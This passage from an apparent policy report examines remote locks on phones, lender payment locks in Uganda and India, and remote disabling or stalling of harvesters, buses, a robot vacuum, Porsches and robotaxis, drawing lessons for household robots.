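The 77 percent figure may include phones that thieves tried and failed to set up, because an erased phone contacts Apple's server to request its certificate. The police said they were still working with Apple to understand the data. But Commander James Conway, who led the force's work on phone theft, told MPs that about three quarters of the exported phones were back in use overseas. If most of them were in use, many locks had been released or circumvented.

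Apple emphasized another explanation, the trade in parts. In its *Written Evidence* (2025), it told the committee that a thief who cannot reactivate a phone will probably have it stripped, and that the parts can be worth more than the whole device. Repairers pay extra for genuine electronics, which are difficult to counterfeit. The MPs were sceptical. According to The Independent, they noted in an October 2025 letter to the Home Secretary that 78 percent of stolen devices had later connected to foreign networks. A dismantled phone cannot connect to a network, though a dealer might have tried to set it up first and dismantled it when that failed.

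Apple extended the activation lock to parts in October 2024. When a repairer installs a part from a locked iPhone, the phone being repaired detects this and notifies the customer. Some parts still work in another iPhone of the same model, but certain features work less well. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst at the consultancy S-RM, told the MPs that this limits the value of stolen parts but does not eliminate it.

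A similar lock could protect the motors, batteries and sensors of household robots, but it would be better for the lock to trigger a warning than to reduce the robot's performance. While a slightly worse phone display is a nuisance, a robot arm that responds less accurately after a repair could hurt someone.

### Should a report of theft be enough to block a phone?

From October 2023 the Metropolitan Police asked Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone whose IMEI had been reported as lost or stolen. Without those services, a smartphone loses much of its value. The block would work worldwide and protect owners who had never turned on a lock. Neither company had agreed by the time Scates and Conway appeared before the MPs in June 2025.

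The main disagreement was over who should be able to order a block. Whoever has the account password controls an activation lock, but an IMEI block would depend on a claim of ownership, and Apple's Gary Davis told the committee that such claims are often false. He said that more than 1,000 people a month try to impersonate Apple customers to obtain their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. These people could also use false theft reports to get customers' phones blocked, as could an abusive partner or a seller who had already been paid for the phone.

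The police had raised this concern with Vodafone, which already blocks stolen phones on its British network. Vodafone said it saw no significant abuse and could reverse any mistake. But its experience may understate the risk of a global block. A phone blocked on British networks still works on Wi-Fi and abroad, so blackmailers have little to gain from having it blocked. They could demand more if the phone stopped working everywhere.

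Google's Simon Wingrove gave a different reason for hesitating. Google identifies customers by their accounts, while mobile operators built and maintain the list of stolen IMEIs for their own use. He said the whole industry would need to agree on a safe way to use that list for other purposes.

Several MPs suspected a commercial motive, because victims buy replacement phones and new users of stolen ones may pay for services. Davis rejected this and said Apple had spent hundreds of millions protecting its devices. He also complained that the police rarely sent Apple requests about stolen phones. Scates had testified that the force passed on every IMEI it received, but he was describing a system that supplied mobile operators.

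Dion Price, whose company Trustonic locks phones for lenders and operators in 35 countries, thought the real problem was that owners had to choose their own protection. He compared phones with cars, whose drivers do not have to understand the immobilizer or remember to turn it on. He proposed registering every phone as it enters the country, so that an owner could have a stolen phone locked within 30 seconds of reporting the theft. Price has a financial interest in the idea because his company sells this kind of service. His proposal would create a central system able to lock almost any phone in Britain, with the same risks as the telematics servers that researchers broke into.

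Shortly after the hearing, Apple wrote that it was considering how to block phones by IMEI. In March 2026 the Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave the industry until June to commit to making stolen phones unusable anywhere in the world. He said in the force's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft* that he would otherwise ask the government to legislate.

That June, Apple and the police announced an agreement. They now share the identifiers of stolen phones so that both can see whether a phone comes back into use. Apple also made what the police called a global change to its security system. Rowley still asked the government to prepare minimum technical standards in case the companies failed to deliver, and to require every phone company to publish how many stolen devices reconnect. Those figures are needed to judge whether the locks work, because the number of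 thefts also depends on policing.

### Newer protections and the fall in theft

The original activation lock did little to stop a thief who had watched the owner type the passcode, because the thief could use it to turn off Find My and the lock along with it. Apple responded in early 2024 with Stolen Device Protection. Away from familiar places such as home or work, the phone requires a face or fingerprint scan to show saved passwords. To change the account password, the user must pass a scan, wait an hour and pass another, which gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost.

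About 55 percent of eligible British devices had Stolen Device Protection by June 2025. Apple turned it on by default in early 2026 with iOS 26.4, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026).

Google and Samsung concentrated on the moment of the theft. Many Android phones can now lock the screen when their motion sensors detect a snatch, or when someone takes the phone offline in a suspicious way. Wingrove told MPs that in about six months these features had produced hundreds of thousands of locks that Google believed were genuine. A false alarm delays the owner by only a few seconds, because the passcode reopens the phone, so Google can make the detector sensitive. That would be riskier in a robot, which might be supporting someone when it froze.

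Early results from Apple's changes are promising but vague. Rowley said that the vast majority of iPhones stolen in London could no longer be reset, according to BOL News' *Apple collaboration helps cut London iPhone theft by 18%, police say*. But the force itself announced only that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been reactivated.

Most of the recent fall in London's phone thefts probably has another cause. In the notes to the Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, the force reported 6,700 fewer offences in London in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of 20.6 percent. Westminster alone had 4,500 fewer, a fall of 45.8 percent. These figures allow a comparison with the rest of the city:

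| January to May | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westminster | About 9,800 | About 5,300 | −46% |
| Rest of London | About 22,700 | About 20,500 | −10% |

A worldwide software change should reduce the value of a stolen phone equally in every part of the city. The police, however, had concentrated on Westminster, with drones, fast electric bikes and twice as many officers in the West End. The 10 percent fall elsewhere is therefore a better estimate of the software's maximum effect by then, although it would be too low if some thieves had moved from Westminster to other areas. Even that fall may not be due to the software. Phone locks don't prevent vehicle offences, yet these also fell by 9 percent in London in the year to June 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London, after Met boosts local policing*.

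Phone theft had also fallen by 12 percent in 2025, before Apple made its changes, and it did not fall faster after the June agreement. If the two police releases count offences in the same way, it fell by about 16 percent from June to August 2026, compared with nearly 21 percent in the first five months of the year. The effect could still grow, since a gang may need several failed shipments before it stops paying thieves for iPhones.

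### Deceiving the owner

As phone makers strengthened activation locks, thieves increasingly targeted the owners who could remove them. In October 2026 the Metropolitan Police said early data indicated that more criminals were posing as trusted organisations and contacting victims on their other devices to get passwords and account details. Some threatened the victims. Apple had described the same problem to Parliament a year earlier, including aggressive messages telling owners to remove a stolen phone from their accounts.

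Car thieves responded to immobilizers in much the same way, by stealing keys. A phone thief has an advantage because the owner can hand over a password from anywhere in the world, long after the theft. The phone also keeps its resale value while the thief waits for an answer.

More than 95 percent of iCloud accounts use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to the password. This helps when a thief has only the password, but not when a fake message persuades the owner to release the lock. The owner of a missing household robot would be an easy target, especially if the robot had recorded video inside the home. A manufacturer could require a waiting period before anyone releases a robot that its owner has reported stolen, and use that time to warn the owner through a separate channel.

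Criminals may profit from the owner's accounts as well as the phone. Conway described four members of a smuggling network, convicted in November 2024, who had got into phone owners' bank and cryptocurrency accounts. The police estimated that they stole about £5.1 million this way.

### Locked phones and their rightful owners

The lock can also shut out legitimate owners. Around the beginning of 2017, some iPhone owners who tried to set up a new or newly restored phone found it locked to a stranger's account, which their own password could not unlock. MacRumors' *Apple's Activation Lock Website Played Key Role in Hack* (2017) suggested that people had used these phones' serial numbers to get around the lock on other devices.

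Apple had just removed a public website that let anyone check whether a device was locked, and MacRumors thought the same abuse might be why. Honest buyers had used the site to avoid locked phones, so closing it made buying a used phone riskier.

Used devices often stay locked because the seller forgot to remove them from an account. One reader commenting on MacRumors' *Apple Launches Self-Serve Portal for Initiating Activation Lock Removal Requests* (2021) had to ask the original owner of a used Apple Watch for an Apple ID and password to set it up. The buyer's request was legitimate, but phone thieves ask for the same information. Other buyers never reach the previous owner. Apple's portal let people ask the company to remove a lock.

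A working phone that nobody can unlock has little use except as a source of parts. Apple will not repair it, replace it or accept it for trade-in. The lock on parts reduces its value further, because it applies whether the phone was stolen or its owner forgot the password. As a result, some working phones will be scrapped, and theft statistics don't count this waste.

Heirs face a similar problem if they inherit a phone without its password. California's law requires that an "authorized user" be able to reverse the lock, but it does not mention heirs or executors. The manufacturer therefore decides what proof to accept from the family.

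According to Apple's guidance for administrators, a company or school can link the lock to itself rather than to an employee's or student's personal account, and then turn it off when that person leaves. A care agency that lends robots to its clients could do the same, and then reuse a robot after a client's death without asking the family for a password.

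## Phones locked for missed payments

A lender has to be able to remove a payment lock as reliably as it applies one, because a borrower who pays is entitled to a working phone.

In India, lenders arranged with phone manufacturers to disable defaulters' phones through a built-in app, according to Storyboard18's *RBI device blocking clampdown triggers 20 monthly rise in smartphone loan defaults*. Other lenders use their own lock. PayJoy, a San Francisco company with large operations in Mexico, has financed smartphones this way since 2016, according to *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021).

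When a manufacturer or software company runs the lock, a lender whose records show an overdue payment notifies that company, whose server then sends a command to the app on the phone. After the borrower pays, the same chain has to work again to release the phone. The Finance Industry Development Council (FIDC), which represents Indian non-bank lenders, warns in a letter, *Submission on Draft Reserve Bank of India … Amendment Directions* (2026), that a release can be late because another company has not passed on information, because software has failed, or because the phone is offline. USASF blamed similar failures for some of its wrongful car disables.

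### A lockable solar system in Uganda

The economists Gertler, Green and Wolfram tested a payment lock in a field experiment on solar power systems rather than phones. Their partner, Fenix International, sold Ugandan households small systems on credit. The most popular one could run LED lamps and a radio and charge a phone. If a customer missed a payment, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the next payment. Fenix also made cash loans for school fees to customers who had paid off their system, again using the system as security.

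In May 2019 the researchers sent text messages to 27,081 of these customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested in a school-fee loan. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three loan offers. Every offer was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings ($81), with a deposit of 50,000 shillings and 100 daily payments of 3,000. The offers differed only in the lock:

| Group | Told the loan came with a lock? | Lock actually used? | Took the loan | Repaid in full within 200 days |
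|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secured | Yes | Yes | 217 of 498 (44%) | 66% |
| Surprise unsecured | Yes | No | 376 of 821 (46%) | About 52% |
| Unsecured | No | No | 438 of 855 (51%) | 47% |

The lock therefore raised the share of borrowers who fully repaid by 19 percentage points.

A lock could improve repayment by giving borrowers a reason to pay, or by discouraging people who expect to default from taking the loan. The surprise group, who accepted a lock and then learned they would not have one, helps separate these effects. They repaid about 5 points more often than the unsecured group. Neither group faced a lock, so this difference reflects who accepted the loan. The secured group repaid about 13 points more often than the surprise group. Both had accepted a lock but only the secured group faced one, so this difference reflects the incentive to pay.

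Gertler and colleagues conclude that incentives account for about two thirds of the effect and selection for one third. This split is less certain than the total effect because the selection estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some households in the surprise group learned before paying the deposit that they would have no lock, but incentives still explained most of the effect among those who paid before finding out.

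The lock probably did more than remind people to pay, since every borrower received text reminders before and after a payment was due. Its incentive effect was concentrated among customers who had been slower to pay for their solar systems. Better payers already had a reason to repay on time, because it helped them qualify for future loans.

### Returns to the lender

The lock reduced Fenix's losses but did not make the experimental loans profitable. The average monthly return was −3.7 percent with the lock and −6.9 percent without it. That difference of 3.2 points a month is about 38 points a year. *Digital Collateral*, by Gertler, Green and Wolfram, puts the annual difference at 49 points in its later journal version. Fenix had earned 5.1 percent a month on earlier school-fee loans, which also had a lock. For the experiment, it accepted riskier customers and offered many of them larger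 loans than usual. A lender that can lock devices still has to choose its borrowers carefully.

A deposit can do some of that screening without disabling anything. In a separate experiment with Fenix customers, requiring a deposit reduced the number of borrowers but substantially improved repayment and the lender's profits (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, 2026). But deposits exclude people without savings, who may be the people the lender most wants to reach.

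The Ugandan trial also provides rare data on how often a lender applies the wrong settings. Of the 1,031 loans, 169 started under the wrong contract, so a borrower might have a lock they had not agreed to, or no lock when they had agreed to one. These mistakes lasted 17 days on average. The figure does not measure how often locks were wrongly activated, because a lock has no effect on someone who pays on time. But Fenix made these mistakes while researchers were watching and with three kinds of contract, and a large lender may offer many more.

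### Effects on households

In a household with three school-age children, being offered a loan raised school enrollment from 88 to 91 percent and spending on schooling per child by about a quarter. Households offered a loan did not sell more possessions than the control group or report more trouble paying for food, medicine and other basics.

These benefits came from the loan money and were similar with or without the lock. The argument for the lock is that lenders would not offer such loans without it, which is plausible given how much Fenix lost on the unsecured loans.

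Half the households with a lock went without solar power for at least 50 of the first 200 days. Some may have chosen not to pay on days when they needed little electricity, which the contract allowed. Others presumably did not have the money, and the lock left them without solar power on top of whatever had reduced their income.

Gertler and colleagues use a simple model to show why a stronger lock is not always better. Let *v* be what the device is worth to a borrower over some period, *p* the payment due, and *λ* the share of the device's value that the lock removes. A borrower who has the money will pay if:

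*λ* × *v* ≥ *p*

Suppose a phone is worth 4,000 rupees a month to its owner and the payment is 2,500. If a lock removes half the phone's value, the owner loses 2,000 rupees, which is not enough to make paying worthwhile. If it removes three quarters, the owner would lose 3,000, and so pays. But a borrower who has just lost their job cannot pay in either case, and loses another 1,000 rupees of value under the stronger lock. In the model, people can therefore be best off with a lock of intermediate strength.

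### How India came to allow phone locks

In 2024 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), asked lenders to stop locking phones. Storyboard18 reported that the RBI was concerned about lenders sharing customers' default records with manufacturers, and about the ethics of disabling someone's main digital device. The site also reported that smartphone loan defaults rose 20 percent monthly after the clampdown, and that some lenders drastically slowed their lending. Lenders would predict both changes, but without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the rise in defaults came from losing the lock and how much from loans that were already going bad.

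By October 2025 the RBI was reconsidering, and its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, said it was examining phone locks (Varier, *RBI examining digital phone locking as loan recovery tool, says governor*). The central bank published draft rules on debt collection on February 12, 2026. Some commenters asked it to let lenders restrict financed devices (Reserve Bank of India, *RBI Issues Revised Draft Amendment Directions on ‘Conduct of Regulated Entities’*, 2026). The revised draft of May 20 allowed this under strict conditions.

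The RBI issued the final directions on August 6 in nine parallel sets for different types of lender, from commercial banks to housing finance companies. They take effect on January 1, 2027. The details below come from the set for non-bank lenders (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). BasisPoint Insight's *RBI Allows Banks to Restrict Loan-Financed Phones, Other Devices After Default* (2026) reports the same 30-day wait and gradual restrictions for banks.

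### What a lender may restrict

A lender may restrict a phone, tablet or laptop only to collect the loan that paid for it. The loan agreement must expressly allow this and explain the procedure, and the lender must send notices that list the coming restrictions. If a borrower misses a payment due on March 1, 2027, the earliest dates are:

| Date | Days overdue | What the lender may do |
|---|---|---|
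| March 1 to 30 | 0 to 29 | Send notices, but restrict nothing |
| From March 31 | 30 | Begin gradual restrictions, but not on outgoing calls |
| From April 30 | 60 | Apply all the restrictions in the agreement, including on outgoing calls |

Incoming calls, text messages and the emergency SOS feature must keep working while the phone is restricted. The restrictions must not keep borrowers from doing their jobs, and borrowers must be able to see at any time which ones apply. After the borrower pays what is due, the lender has one hour to lift the restrictions.

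If the manufacturer or operating system provider offers certification for locking software, the lender must obtain it. The lender and the company running the lock may not use contacts, messages, call logs, photos, location history or other personal data on the phone for any purpose. American car lenders, by contrast, use a single device to disable a car and to find it for repossession.

Under the Indian rule, the lender must give up control of the phone once the loan is repaid. An Indian lender therefore could not offer Fenix's school-fee loan against a phone the borrower has already paid off. PayJoy does make loans against paid-off phones. Gertler and colleagues see this reuse as one of the main benefits of lockable devices, since it gives people with few assets something to borrow against. The Indian rule prevents such reuse so that a phone does not stay lockable for as long as its owner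 needs credit.

Lenders could restrict a household robot in stages too. They might turn off conveniences such as laundry first, and always keep help with getting out of bed.

### What changed between May and August

FIDC's letter of May 30 objected to the long wait and to the penalty for mistakes. The Reserve Bank of India (2026) draft for commercial banks had the same 90-day threshold and hourly penalty as the draft that FIDC criticized:

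| | May draft | FIDC's request | Final directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First restriction | 90 days overdue | 30 days overdue | 30 days overdue |
| Notices | After 60 days, with 21 days to pay, then 7 more | After 7 days, with 15 days to pay | Timing set in the loan agreement |
| Internet access | Must stay on | Stays on | Not on the list of essential functions |
| Borrower's work | No specific protection | None proposed | Restrictions must not prevent it |
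| Compensation | 250 rupees an hour, no cap | A single payment of 250 rupees | 250 rupees an hour, up to the amount of the loan |

The Reserve Bank of India says in *RBI Issues Amendment Directions on ‘Conduct of Regulated Entities’* (2026) that it changed the draft after examining the feedback. The new threshold is the one FIDC requested. FIDC had argued that a typical 25,000-rupee loan lasts only about nine months, so a 90-day wait would take up a third of it and give borrowers time to sell the phone. Monthly payments on such a loan are around 2,500 rupees, which FIDC considers a light burden. That may be true for most borrowers, but those who fall behind are likely to be the ones who find the payments hardest to afford.

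The shorter wait still leaves more time to correct errors than American car borrowers often had, and the second stage at 60 days further reduces its effect on borrowers. Borrowers lose more from the removal of the fixed notice periods. The May draft gave them at least 28 days' warning, but a lender can now write a much shorter period into the agreement.

FIDC's request does not explain why internet access was dropped from the list, because its proposal would have left the internet on. The final text introduces its list of essential functions with "such as", so a borrower could still argue that internet access is essential. But a lender could reasonably conclude from the list that it is allowed to switch off mobile data after 30 days.

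### Compensation by the hour

If a lender wrongly restricts a phone, or is to blame for restoring it late, it owes the borrower 250 rupees for every hour until it fixes the problem. Ten hours cost it as much as a typical monthly payment. The hourly rate gives the lender a reason to act quickly, which FIDC's single payment would not. If a wrongful lock lasted a week, the costs on a 25,000-rupee loan would be:

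- FIDC's proposal: 250 rupees
- May draft: 168 × 250 = 42,000 rupees
- final directions: 25,000 rupees, because of the cap

At 250 rupees an hour, compensation reaches the 25,000-rupee cap after 100 hours, or just over four days. A longer lock adds no more hourly compensation, although lenders must also have a policy on compensating borrowers for losses from improper debt collection. The cap is lower for people with cheaper phones. On a 10,000-rupee loan, hourly compensation stops after 40 hours, though the borrower may depend on the phone just as much.

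FIDC said that an hourly penalty could make small loans commercially unviable, but it would be a large expense only for lenders whose wrongful locks were frequent or long-lasting. A wrongful lock that lasts a full day costs the lender 6,000 rupees. If this happens on one loan in 1,000, the average cost is 6 rupees per loan. If it happens on one in ten, the average is 600 rupees, or 2.4 percent of a typical loan.

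The final directions require compensation for a late release only if the reason is "attributable to the NBFC", meaning the non-bank lender, so it is unclear who pays when another company causes the delay. FIDC had described third-party failures and offline phones as beyond the lender's control. If regulators accept this for a company the lender hired to run the lock, a borrower could pay on time, be locked out of the phone for days and receive no compensation. A rule that held lenders responsible for their contractors would avoid this, since lenders, unlike borrowers, can choose a more reliable contractor.

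An hourly rate would also suit wrongly disabled robots better than the flat $500 per car that the American court awarded against USASF, because the harm usually grows the longer a robot stays disabled.

### Which functions are essential?

Indian lenders make much the same case for locks as American car lenders do. The Ugandan results support the claim that locks improve repayment, and the reported slowdown in Indian lending after 2024 suggests that some lenders depended on locks.

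Lawyers and commentators object that phones make poor collateral because people need them for so much else. One lawyer told Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news site, that phones are essential for work, emergencies and government welfare. Business Standard's *RBI examining digital phone locking as loan recovery tool, says governor* points out that a locked phone also keeps borrowers from their contacts and their children's school materials, so their data in effect becomes part of the collateral. The ban on lenders reading personal data does not solve this, because borrowers can lose access to data that nobody else has read.

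FinBox, a credit technology company, asked whether the May draft treated WhatsApp, which many Indians use for work, and UPI, the country's instant payment system, as essential. The question became more important when internet access was removed from the protected list, since both need a connection. For a borrower who normally pays through UPI, the lock might remove the easiest way to pay off the debt. FIDC also warns that some phones need an internet connection to receive the unlock command, so switching off mobile data could delay unlocking.

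The protection for work may cover much of what the list leaves out. A delivery rider who receives orders through an app needs mobile data, so a lender could not lawfully cut it off. But the lender is not allowed to look through the phone to learn which apps the rider uses, and the directions provide no other way to find out. It could ask borrowers before restricting anything and accept that some will exaggerate what they need for work. Or it could leave the internet on for everyone and restrict only entertainment, which would be safer but would put less pressure on borrowers to pay.

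### What lenders and borrowers will learn in 2027

The Ugandan result may not hold in India. Fenix's customers could lose their electricity as soon as they missed a payment, but an Indian borrower will lose nothing for 30 days and keep some phone functions after that, which should weaken the incentive to repay. But many people value a phone more than a small solar system, which would make even a partial lock more effective. Fenix's customers had also paid off one loan already, while many Indian phone buyers will be borrowing from a lender for the first time, so selection could matter more in India.

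As with starter interrupters, it is unclear whether borrowers will share in any savings, and nobody can yet estimate the rate of wrongful locks. The directions for non-bank lenders require a complaints procedure but don't require lenders to publish how many phones they restrict, how many of those restrictions are mistaken or how long it takes to release a phone. Complaints alone will give a poor estimate, because some borrowers will not know that they are entitled to compensation of 250 rupees an hour, and someone who bought a financed phone secondhand may find it restricted but have no right to the compensation, which goes to the borrower.

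Collecting the evidence will also take time. If someone signs a loan on January 1, 2027, and misses the first payment on February 1, the lender cannot restrict the phone until March 3.

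## Vehicles and household robots that depend on their makers

People who have paid for a product in full can still lose the use of it if it depends on its maker's servers or software. The maker may send a command that disables it, the servers may fail, or the company may close. The evidence of these events is weaker than the court records on starter interrupters because it comes mostly from press reports, company statements and owners' investigations.

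### Harvesters stolen in Ukraine

In spring 2022 Russian troops emptied a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. According to CNN's *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, they took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters worth $300,000 each. They moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS showed them in a village. When the thieves tried to start the harvesters, they found someone had locked them remotely.

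CNN's account of the lock comes from one unnamed contact in Melitopol and does not identify who sent the command. Farm Equipment, a trade publication, credited the dealership, Agrotek, but its source was the CNN report.

If the contact was right, the lock kept the thieves from using the harvesters but did not return the machines to their owner. The contact also thought the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock, and said they could still make some money from spare parts if that failed. Thieves who export locked iPhones can also try to bypass the lock or sell the parts.

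The machines apparently came from the dealer's stock, so the lock harmed no customer. But the same function would work just as well on a harvester a farmer had bought, and a wrongful activation at harvest time could make the farmer lose part of a crop.

### Could a Chinese manufacturer stop Oslo's buses?

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and neighboring Akershus, investigated this possibility in 2025. It took two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, into an isolated space inside a mountain.

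Yutong could reach each of its buses directly to update software and diagnose faults, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. It did so over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card, and its access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it inoperable. The bus's cameras were not connected to the internet.

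Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus this way. Yutong said it "strictly complies" with the law, according to Telegrafi's *'Alarm' in Norway as Chinese-made buses can reportedly be stopped remotely*, which cites the Guardian. Even if that is true, a company that follows the law today can still keep a connection that it, its government or an intruder could misuse later. The experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

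The VDL bus avoided the problem because it could not receive updates remotely. According to ScandAsia, a mechanic has to connect to it physically to change its software. This prevents a remote shutdown through an update, but fixing a dangerous software fault requires a mechanic to connect to every bus.

All outside communication with a Yutong bus's critical systems passes through a single point, where Ruter can cut it off. Ruter is also introducing a way to delay incoming signals so that it can inspect an update before the bus receives it. The delay would hold back urgent fixes too, so Ruter needs staff who can review updates quickly.

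Ruter could also write stricter security requirements into its next purchase. Someone buying a single household robot can't test it inside a mountain, as Ruter did, or influence the contract. A regulator or consumer organization could run the same kind of test for many buyers and publish what each manufacturer can switch off.

### A robot vacuum that stopped after its owner blocked its reports

In 2025 an engineer named Harishankar reported that his $300 iLife A11 robot vacuum had been constantly sending data to its manufacturer without his consent. He blocked the servers that collected the data but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a while and then would not turn on.

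The service center found nothing wrong with the vacuum. Each time it came back, it ran for a few days and stopped again, until the center refused further repairs because the warranty had run out. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that Harishankar then searched the vacuum's logs and found a command recorded at the exact time it had stopped. When he reversed the command, the vacuum worked.

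Harishankar's account is good evidence that a stored command disabled his iLife vacuum, but weaker evidence about who sent the command and why. The story rests on his account, and Tom's Hardware published no reply from iLife. He left open whether a person had punished him or a program had enforced a rule. The pattern of failures fits a program better, because after technicians cleared the command and tested the vacuum on a network that blocked nothing, it failed again only once it was back in his home, where it could not send its reports.

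iLife had told buyers about some of what the vacuum did. 80 Level notes that the product page clearly disclosed its laser scanning, which it used to map rooms. Knowing that a vacuum makes a map does not tell the buyer that the map leaves the house, or that the vacuum may stop working if its reports don't get through.

A manufacturer could have a legitimate reason to require reports from a robot, such as detecting batteries likely to overheat. It could tell buyers about the requirement before the sale and have the robot display why it has stopped. With such a message, Harishankar could have chosen between restoring the connection and returning the vacuum under warranty, and the service center would have known what to look for.

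### Porsches that would not start in Russia

On November 28, 2025, dealers in Russia began receiving many more calls from Porsche owners whose cars would not start or cut out soon after starting. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reports failures in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities.

The problem involved the factory-fitted Vehicle Tracking System, an anti-theft device that communicates by satellite. According to The Independent's *Porsches across Russia suddenly stop working*, the device treats a lost connection as a possible theft and immobilizes the engine. An ordinary factory immobilizer needs no outside signal, but once it is connected to a tracker, a failure far away can stop the car.

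A representative of Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said someone might have done this deliberately, but offered no evidence. The suspicion is understandable because Porsche stopped supplying cars to Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. But Porsche still owns three Russian subsidiaries that it has been unable to sell, so it would have had something to lose by disabling its customers' cars.

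A lost connection would explain why cars of many models failed in several cities within days. It does not rule out sabotage, since somebody could have cut the connection on purpose.

Worn-out or faulty tracking units could also have disabled some cars. Red Hot Cyber's *Porsche Russia Alarm Issues Spark Widespread Vehicle Immobilization* (2025) reports that complaints about older units go back years. Porsche described a similar fault in the United States in *Various Vehicles with 3G VTS* (2022), a bulletin for its dealers. A malfunction in the tracking unit prevented the engine from starting, and the problem was "permanent without workshop intervention", so the device can disable a car without anyone intending it. However, units that wear out one by one would be more likely to cause failures spread over time than a sudden increase.

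Heise's *Porsche in Russia* reported that Porsche AG, the German parent company, said it was not responsible because the Russian cars had a country-specific version of the system, and that other markets were unaffected. This is consistent with a failure in whatever service supported the Russian version, but Heise reported that the cause was still unknown.

Owners had no official support in Russia, so they relied on dealers and each other to get their cars running again. Many may not have realized that the tracker could stop the car. Porsche says on its website that the device works covertly and does not need to be switched on each day.

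The manufacturer of a household robot may also leave a country because of war, sanctions or poor sales. If the robots' theft lock engages when the server stops responding, every one of its robots in that country could lock itself.

### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights and in the middle of intersections.

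Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), mobile networks also failed, which would have made it harder for cars and staff to communicate.

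Waymo refused to tell city officials how many cars each remote employee handles, so an invented example has to serve here. Suppose that 300 cars share 10 remote employees, and that each answer takes one minute. On an ordinary day a car asks for help after every two hours of driving and gets an answer almost immediately. During a power cut, it asks after every 10 minutes of driving. The employees can give only 10 answers a minute, so each car gets one every 30 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for the other 20. When all the employees are busy:

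time stopped per question = (cars × minutes per answer ÷ employees) − minutes driven between questions

| Remote employees | Driving time between questions | Time stopped per question | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 hours | About 1 minute | 2 or 3 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 200 |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 100 |

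No car in the example is faulty, and the staffing would be generous on an ordinary day. Doubling the staff helps exactly as much as halving how often the cars request help. Waymo has announced software that gives its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests.

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says more than 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled, but it may have counted some more than once, since Fortune (2025) reported that the company operated only "hundreds" in the city. SFCTA also says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

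Some taxis also blocked each other. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This was also a remote disable, but it moved the cars out of the way before stopping them.

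At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologized and said it had trained more staff for its emergency hotline and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. In one case it had taken almost an hour to respond to the city. Waymo and city officials agreed that the company relied too heavily on police and firefighters to move its cars. The delays mostly affected people who had no contract with Waymo.

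### Baidu's taxis in Wuhan

Driverless taxis also stopped in large numbers in Wuhan, China, on the evening of March 31, 2026. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who said that at least 100 taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had stopped. Many stood in the middle of the road. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions, but the police said nobody was hurt.

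The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media said that a few stayed inside for nearly two hours. A message on one car's screen asked the passenger to stay seated with his belt on because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who offered him a refund and told him he could leave, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In other cases, according to 数智研究社's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the emergency buttons and phones in the cars failed to get passengers effective help, and traffic police had to rescue them.

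The same commentary says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a safety response that stopped each car where it was. Baidu had not published a cause by early September, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. If it is correct, the cars worked as designed. Stopping is reasonable for one faulty car on a quiet street, but not for 100 cars on a city's main roads, where each one is an obstacle that other drivers do not expect.

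Chinese regulators reacted more strongly than the officials in San Francisco, and stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*). In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that the suspension had ended. Baidu suspended its taxis in Wuhan on April 1 and brought them back in August, but only in some suburban districts.

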